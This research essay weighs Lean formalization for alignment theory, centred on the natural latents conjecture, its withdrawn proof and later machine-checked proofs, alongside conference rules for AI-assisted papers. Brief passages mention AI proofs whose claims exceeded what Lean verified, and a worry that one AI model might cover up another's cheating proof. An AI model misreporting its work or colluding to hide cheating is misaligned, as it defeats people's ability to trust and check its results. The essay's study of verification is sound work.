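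Suppose action 1 succeeds with a probability that an adversary can vary between 40% and 60%, and action 2 succeeds half the time. Action 2 then gives the best guaranteed success rate, 50%. Kosoy's 2024 work on imprecise bandits gives an algorithm whose regret against the best guaranteed total grows roughly like √T over T rounds for certain classes of hypotheses. The proof needs concentration inequalities for an adversary that reacts to the past, and the geometry of the convex sets.

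Lean already has proofs of the regret bounds for ordinary bandits and many results from martingale theory. A version of the theory with finitely many outcomes and actions looks feasible to formalize, although there seems to be no public formalization yet. The wider theory is harder to assess because its central definitions have changed between papers, and there is no agreed regret bound to formalize for an agent acting in an open-ended environment.

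### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory studies models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions, as in neural networks. Its main theorem, due to Sumio Watanabe, concerns Bayesian learning. If Lₙ is the average loss of the best parameters on n cases, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the data is

$$nL_n+\lambda\ln n-(m-1)\ln\ln n+O_p(1),$$

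where the last term stays bounded in probability. The learning coefficient λ depends on how quickly the volume of nearly optimal parameters shrinks, and m is a whole number that corrects for logarithms. For regular models with d parameters λ is d/2, and for singular ones it can be much smaller.

Let a and b be parameters between 0 and 1. If the excess loss is a² + b², the parameters with excess loss below 0.0001 fill about 0.00008 of the unit square, and λ = 1. If the excess loss is a²b², they fill about 0.056 of the square, roughly 700 times as much, and λ = 1/2. A Bayesian learner therefore penalizes the second model less, though both models have two parameters.

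Lean could check this example with ordinary calculus. The general theorem relies on Hironaka's resolution of singularities, which turns any analytic loss into products of powers like a²b², and no proof assistant seems to have a full proof of it. A project could assume that result and check the rest. But Watanabe's theorem describes a Bayesian posterior as n grows, and no settled theorem connects this to what stochastic gradient descent does to a particular network, which is what alignment researchers want to know.

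### A ranking of the candidates

The table ranks the candidates by readiness and then roughly by usefulness. The effort figures are the author's inferences from reported projects, not published estimates. *LeanMarathon* averaged about 90 lines per result, *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* needed 7,384 lines for ten main theorems, and Freer's project ran for three months. The figures assume that AI agents write the proofs and exclude the time experts would need to review the statements.

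| Candidate | Status | Main obstacle | What a checked proof would offer | Inferred effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | Ready now | Exchangeability argument | Exact conditions for a method that monitors can use | 500–1,500 lines, about a week |
| Sensitive debate, chance of catching a false claim | Ready now | Modeling the debate as a random process | A basis for versions with fallible judges | 500–2,000 lines, one or two weeks |
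| Unhackable rewards, finite policy sets | Ready now | None, with the corrected hypothesis | A reliable statement of a result that was misprinted | 200–500 lines, a few days |
| KL-regularized optimum and DPO | Ready now | Support conditions | A base for theorems about limited models | 200–500 lines, a few days |
| Weak-to-strong gain, squared loss | Ready now | None | A clear view of the convexity assumption | 100–300 lines, a day or two |
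| Reward-model bound | Needs library work | Combining results from several libraries | Explicit constants, though weak ones | 1,000–3,000 lines, a few weeks |
| Unhackable rewards, open policy sets | Needs library work | Topology of visit counts | Confidence in a widely cited negative result | 1,000–3,000 lines, a few weeks |
| Prover-estimator debate | Needs library work | Circuits and online gradient descent | A check on a theorem that has already needed repair | 3,000–10,000 lines, one to three months |
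| Infra-Bayesian bandits | Needs library work | Convex sets of distributions, reactive adversary | A check on long proofs that few people have read | 5,000–20,000 lines, several months |
| Infra-Bayesian agents in open-ended environments | Lacks a settled statement | Changing definitions | Unclear | No sensible estimate |
| Singular learning theory for trained networks | Lacks a settled statement | No theorem linking gradient descent to the Bayesian result | Unclear | No sensible estimate |

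## Would machine-checking change how alignment research is done?

Peer review has let serious errors into the theory that alignment methods use. Zhang gives three examples from reinforcement learning as reasons for formalizing Q-learning:

- Degris and colleagues (2012) studied off-policy actor-critic methods, which improve one policy with data that another policy collected. According to their own erratum, a major result in the peer-reviewed version is entirely wrong.
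- Wan and colleagues (2021) studied methods that maximize the average reward per step instead of a discounted total. They pointed out that an earlier peer-reviewed paper's proof of their main result was not really a proof.
- Borkar's textbook on stochastic approximation had a major gap in its first edition, which the second edition describes and fixes.

Lean would not have accepted any proof of the false result. In the other two cases, anyone formalizing the argument would have had to leave a `sorry` at the faulty step. This would have helped newcomers most, because experts, according to Zhang, know of further gaps that nobody has documented publicly.

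Using Lean was hardly possible at the time, though, and Mathlib's limited support for differential equations is still an obstacle. The work has since become easier. Zhang knew no Lean at the start and finished the Q-learning formalization in three months of part-time work, using language models to learn Lean and search Mathlib.

### Translating concepts between minds

The best-documented example from alignment research itself is a theorem about natural latents. Researchers study these to work out when one mind's concepts can be translated into another's, such as between a person and an AI system. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents that make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables, or latents.

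A latent mediates between observations if the observations are independent once the latent's value is known. It is redundant if each observation alone determines it. A natural latent has both properties. In a gas at equilibrium, for example, the temperature is a natural latent for two distant regions. It can be worked out from either region alone, and once it is known, the detailed state of one region gives no information about the other.

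If the person's latent Λ is natural and the AI system's latent Λ′ mediates, then Λ is a function of Λ′. For any fixed value of Λ′, the observations are independent, but either one still determines Λ. Two independent quantities that are always equal must be constant, so Λ has only one possible value for each value of Λ′. The AI system's concept therefore contains all the information in the person's. Only natural latents have this guarantee, because the AI system might use X₁ or X₂ itself as its latent, and Λ has to be a function of whichever it uses.

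Real concepts satisfy these conditions only approximately, and two quantities measure the error. H(A∣B) is the uncertainty about A, in bits, that remains after learning B, where a fair coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty. I(A;B∣C) is how much learning B reduces the uncertainty about A for someone who already knows C.

| Condition | Error for a stochastic natural latent | Error for a deterministic natural latent |
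|---|---|---|
| Mediation | I(X₁;X₂∣Λ) | I(X₁;X₂∣Λ) |
| Redundancy in X₁ | I(Λ;X₂∣X₁) | H(Λ∣X₁) |
| Redundancy in X₂ | I(Λ;X₁∣X₂) | H(Λ∣X₂) |

A stochastic natural latent may contain extra randomness that neither observation reveals. Suppose a mirror fogs up and a person gets goose bumps whenever the temperature is below 10 °C, and never otherwise. The exact temperature is then a stochastic natural latent with no error. After looking at the mirror, someone learns nothing more about the temperature from the person's skin. But the exact temperature isn't a deterministic natural latent, because neither observation determines it. The variable "below 10 °C or not" is a deterministic natural latent, because either observation determines it.

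Stochastic natural latents are fairly easy to find in data, while deterministic ones give cleaner guarantees of translation. Wentworth and Lorell therefore conjectured that whenever a good stochastic natural latent exists, a nearly as good deterministic one exists too. With the errors added up, the conjecture is that there is a constant C such that, for any X₁, X₂ and Λ, some function Γ of the observations satisfies

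$$I(X_1;X_2\mid\Gamma)+H(\Gamma\mid X_1)+H(\Gamma\mid X_2)\;\le\;C\,\big(I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda)+I(\Lambda;X_2\mid X_1)+I(\Lambda;X_1\mid X_2)\big).$$

Suppose the mirror and the skin each indicate cold half the time, but disagree 11% of the time. The simplest Γ, a constant, has no redundancy error but leaves the whole connection between mirror and skin unexplained, for a total error of 0.50 bits. Copying the mirror also gives a total error of 0.50 bits, because the mirror's reading can't be fully inferred from the skin's. No other function has a lower total.

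A stochastic latent can do better. Let Λ match the two signals with probability 0.95 when they agree, and let it be a coin toss when they disagree. Its three errors are about 0.07, 0.10 and 0.10 bits, which add up to 0.275 before rounding. C must therefore be at least 0.50/0.275, or about 1.82. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Gillen and Harwood (2026) found no larger ratio for observations with two possible values. Their searches with three values mostly gave 1.79.

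### The proof that failed

In August 2025, after about four months of work on the problem, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. They believed that C was at most 9. The proof had three steps:

1. Replace the latent with a new one drawn using only one observation. In the example, someone looks at the mirror and then picks a temperature at random from those that usually go with its state. This removes one redundancy error completely, and a lemma was supposed to limit the increase in the others.
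2. Improve the new latent until no error can fall without another rising.
3. Merge all values of the latent that imply the same probabilities for the observations. What remains is a deterministic latent.

Gillen and Harwood began working through the proof for practice and perhaps to improve the constant. After about 20 hours, they found that the lemma in the first step was false. With Lorell's help, they strengthened their counterexamples until the error was unbounded.

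The mistake was in an approximation. The lemma's proof compared two distributions through the differences between the square roots of their probabilities, and kept only the leading term for small differences. Suppose one distribution gives an outcome probability 4z and the other gives it z. As z shrinks, the difference between the square roots, 2√z − √z, goes to zero. But the omitted terms depend on that difference divided by 2√z, which is always 1/2, so they never become negligible.

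Wentworth and Lorell had already seen similar counterexamples in their numerical tests, but put them down to rounding errors. Gillen and Harwood suspected the same at first, and one of them spent a day looking for a bug in the code. They later found a real bug in the software they used for high-precision arithmetic, which probably made the results harder to trust. Anyone trying to prove the lemma in Lean would have got stuck on this step, because the lemma is false.

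Other work already depended on the result. Wentworth and Lorell had expected it to be "foundational for basically all of our work on natural latents" and planned to mostly stop using stochastic latents. The forum version of *Natural Latents* explains in its introduction that an earlier paper had used stochastic latents for generality, and that the new theorem led to the switch to deterministic ones. The translation theorem still holds, since it starts from a deterministic latent. But for a year, nobody knew whether focusing on deterministic latents meant missing useful stochastic ones.

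### The proof that nobody can explain

Lorell spent about a month experimenting with ways to use language models on the problem. In August 2026, he announced a complete Lean proof with C = 1,771. The theorem holds with this same constant for observations with any finite number of values.

AI models had checked the proof for exploits, compared the formal statement with the intended one, and found no problem. One reader objected that an AI model reading another's dishonest proof might become dishonest too and hide the cheating. Another researcher provided better evidence, having written a separate Lean version of the conjecture by hand before the announcement. A small amount of connecting code turned Lorell's proof into a proof of that version, and the result passed Comparator, the tool for checking untrusted proofs. The two statements could still share a mistake, but only if two people made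 it independently.

Other people quickly improved the result. Contributors cut the constant to 698 and later to 96, and the one who reached 96 expected it to fall below 10 soon. Another raised the lower bound to 1.948. The table shows what each figure implies when the stochastic errors add up to 0.001 bits.

| Constant | Evidence | Limit on the total deterministic error |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Ordinary proof, later withdrawn | 0.009 bits |
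| 1,771 | Lean proof | 1.77 bits |
| 698 | Lean proof | 0.70 bits |
| 96 | Lean proof | 0.096 bits |
| At least 1.948 | Lower bound | Can't be below about 0.0019 bits in general |

With two yes-or-no observations, a constant or a copy always has a total error of at most 0.5 bits, so the first two Lean bounds add nothing here. They are more useful for larger observations. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are strings of 2,000 random bits that share their first 1,000 bits and are otherwise independent. The shared half is then a perfect natural latent, while a constant or a copy has an error of 1,000 bits, so an error of 1.77 bits would be very small by comparison.

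The people who improved the constant did not first need to check Lorell's argument themselves. This is the main benefit Lean's supporters promise. The Simons Foundation article on Lean describes a "trust bottleneck", in which mathematicians rely mostly on papers by people they know or in journals they trust, because nobody can check everything. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, compares the mathematician to a program manager who designs a project for people around the world to fill in. Wentworth and Lorell's first proof was also public, but others had to spend days on it before they knew whether they could use it.

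The collaboration also showed how easily statements go wrong. One contributor, working mainly with GPT-5.6, produced a Lean proof for any number of observations and was satisfied with the formal statements after reading them, but then noticed that the theorem covered only a weaker kind of natural latent. The weaker kind is determined by all the observations together, even with any one left out, whereas the intended kind is determined by each observation alone. Further Lean proofs closed the gap. In Lorell's own repository, the main theorem at first still had the constant 1,771 even though a lemma had already lowered it to 698.

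The most common complaint was that the proof explained little. Lorell declined to write it out in prose, joking that it was unfit "for even impolite human company". When a reader asked why such a simple statement was so hard to prove, Lorell had no idea but hoped a simpler proof would show why. Another researcher, who had spent about three weeks trying to get a proof from Claude Fable, promised to study the argument once someone reached a small constant. The size of the constant is a reasonable test of whether a proof is worth studying, because if the best constant is about 2, a proof that reaches only 500 probably relies on estimates that have little to do with the structure of the problem.

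### Demski's experience

Abram Demski tried a looser way of working with Lean. *What comes with cheap math?* describes Demski's two months of AI-assisted research with Anson Berns, whose Lean project on programs that read each other's code was discussed earlier. They studied logical inductors, idealized reasoners that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them as they compute for longer. A logical inductor can represent either human scientific progress or an AI system that keeps improving, so researchers can study mathematically when humans should trust such a system.

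Demski asked Claude to verify everything in Lean, but had not read the Lean proofs or even the formal statements. Demski asked AI models how the proofs had gone and whether they established what the ordinary text claimed, and studied the ordinary proofs as in any mathematics paper. Several times this exposed big gaps between the claims and what Lean had verified. Demski expects there are more, which seems right, since an AI model that misreads a statement once may well misread it again.

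Most of the work would have remained even if the text had matched the Lean code perfectly. Demski also had to judge whether the text captured the original intuitions and whether those intuitions fit reality. After a couple of weeks of trying to understand the results, Demski expected to need at least a couple more for a rough draft, and couldn't say whether AI had sped up the project. Demski calls the backlog "intellectual debt", after the technical debt that programmers build up when they write code faster than they can clean it up.

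The model of trust has several known weaknesses that Lean can't detect:

- It does not handle self-fulfilling prophecies, where a prediction changes the thing it predicts.
- It relies on a simple decision theory that gives questionable advice when others can predict one's choices.
- It concerns only whether an AI system is trained towards the right goal, and not whether training succeeds in giving it that goal.

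### Proofs or definitions?

Agent foundations is the branch of alignment research that looks for a mathematical theory of goals, concepts and decisions. Researchers disagree about whether it needs better proofs or better definitions. Quinn Dougherty, who also criticizes proof-based alignment, doubts that proof assistants will help the field much, because its researchers care more about understanding an argument than verifying it. A friend of Dougherty's suggested dividing a million-line proof among 1,000 experts. Dougherty guessed that this would give two or three times as much assurance as trusting the computer, but not the understanding that mathematicians want.

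The history of natural latents partly supports this view. When Wentworth and Lorell learned of the flaw, one of their first questions was whether they had been measuring errors the wrong way, which is a question about definitions. One person who used a lot of computing power on the conjecture doubted that it mattered much to the wider research program. If that is right, a lot of effort went into a theorem mainly because it was a clear target and an enjoyable challenge. This may become more common as AI makes proofs easier to produce, since a precise conjecture is much easier to give to an AI system than a vague question about which concept to use.

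But Wentworth and Lorell say that this theorem delayed their work for months. The false proof then misled them about what they could safely build on. A correct proof, or an early failure in Lean, would have been valuable even if nobody learned anything from reading it.

Proofs and counterexamples can also improve definitions. After Lorell's announcement, a reader proposed a stronger theorem in which the deterministic latent must have no more mediation error than the stochastic one. Another reader consulted Claude Opus 5, which found a counterexample. In the mirror and skin example, suppose the stochastic latent reveals the mirror's state 1% of the time and is blank otherwise. Its mediation error is 0.495 bits, and its redundancy errors add up to 0.005 bits. A constant latent has a mediation error of 0.50 bits, which exceeds the new limit. Every other deterministic latent has at least 0.50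 bits of redundancy error, 100 times as much as the stochastic one. This ratio can be made arbitrarily large by revealing the mirror's state less often.

The reader accepted that this version was false and began looking for a weaker one. The counterexample also showed why the original theorem adds the errors together. A random latent can mix two options in any proportion, while a deterministic latent is limited to one of them. Arguments like this help researchers understand their definitions and can be checked by hand in a few minutes.

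Proof assistants are still worth using despite the shortage of good definitions, but selectively. They are most useful once other work depends on a theorem, as it did here. When a definition is likely to change soon, looking for counterexamples is probably a better use of time than finishing a formal proof.

### Mathematics as a sign of careful thought

An elaborate mathematical model used to be some evidence that the economist who published it had thought hard about the subject. As Demski points out, AI can now produce the mathematics without the thought, so impressive formulas should count as weaker evidence than they did. Lean verification doesn't restore the lost evidence, because an author can always add assumptions until the desired conclusion follows. In the Simons Foundation article, Alex Kontorovich, an adviser to the organization that develops Lean, notes that journals consider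 whether a paper is correct and whether it is interesting. Lean checks only correctness, so it will certify even a trivial statement such as 17 + 18 = 35.

STOC, the leading conference in theoretical computer science, has already changed its rules for 2027 in response to AI. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them, so authors may be unable to explain their results or answer basic questions about them. The program committee, which has 99 members, also feared being overwhelmed by submissions. Submissions to two other theory conferences, SODA and ITCS, had risen by 50% and 66% in a year, and those to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, had tripled to 60,000.

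The main changes, according to the call for papers from STOC, are:

- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- Authors give their names, and every paper is public from the start.
- Authors must disclose any substantial use of AI.
- Reviewers may use language models, with the authors' consent.
- Each paper needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains it.

The video is the most direct test of understanding. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for the key ideas behind the proofs, the main difficulties and the reasons the problem matters. A human author must give the talk, but AI may help with the slides. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

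By this standard, the first Lean proof about natural latents would probably have done badly. Lorell could have explained the problem and its importance very well, but not the key ideas of the proof. Yet the theorem was correct, and others could build on it immediately. A conference that wants useful talks has good reason to reject such a paper, but researchers still need somewhere to publish correct results that nobody can explain yet. For natural latents, a forum post and a public code repository worked well.

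STOC's public list has 1,665 submissions despite the five-paper limit, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years and slightly more than the 1,200 to 1,600 the committee had expected. The final number may be lower, because a paper without a video counts as withdrawn. The committee calls the rules experiments, but we can't tell from the total whether there would have been even more papers without the limit.

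None of the listed changes requires a machine-checked proof. Such a requirement would help with correctness, but the committee is mainly worried about numbers, quality and understanding. The requirement could make those problems worse if reviewers treated a Lean file as a mark of quality. To improve correctness, STOC 2026 instead tried letting authors use an AI tool to look for errors before submitting, as Google Research's *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* describes. This takes authors far less work than formalization, but the tool can miss errors that a kernel would catch.

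### Machine-learning venues and alignment funders

Machine-learning conferences have also concentrated on disclosure and AI review. FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, banned AI-generated text in 2026. Authors may now use AI to create content if they disclose it and take full responsibility, as Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Preparing for FAccT 2027*. Under AISTATS's *Call for Papers* for 2027, authors receive an AI review along with the human ones. In 2026, AAAI, a large AI conference, gave an AI review to every paper under full review in its main track, generating almost 23,000 reviews in less than a day.

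A workshop on a topic close to alignment has had the same trouble as STOC. Submissions to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, which covers how neural networks work internally, had more than doubled in seven months by its 2026 edition at ICML. The chairs, who are experts in the subject, often read an abstract three times and still couldn't work out what it claimed. Most such papers report experiments, so a proof assistant would be little help with them.

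No machine-learning conference seems to require machine-checked proofs yet. A general requirement would make little sense, since most papers contain no important theorem and formalizing even a correct one can take a lot of expert time. Conferences could more reasonably ask authors who claim a machine-checked result to include the formal statement, the axiom list and a short explanation of every hypothesis. Reviewers could then spend their time checking whether the theorem matches the paper's claim.

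Alignment funders don't appear to have adopted such rules either, though some already pay for related work. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funded Harwood's part of the work on natural latents. Funders rarely pay people to check someone else's proof, but in this case the check exposed an error that the original researchers had missed for months.

Prizes would be an easy place for funders to start. In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof of their conjecture, and they closed the offer that August when they posted their own mistaken proof. If the offer had included a Lean statement of the conjecture and required a proof that Lean's kernel accepted, it would have stayed open until someone solved the problem. People would have had to agree that the statement was the right one, but only once, before anyone spent months on a proof.
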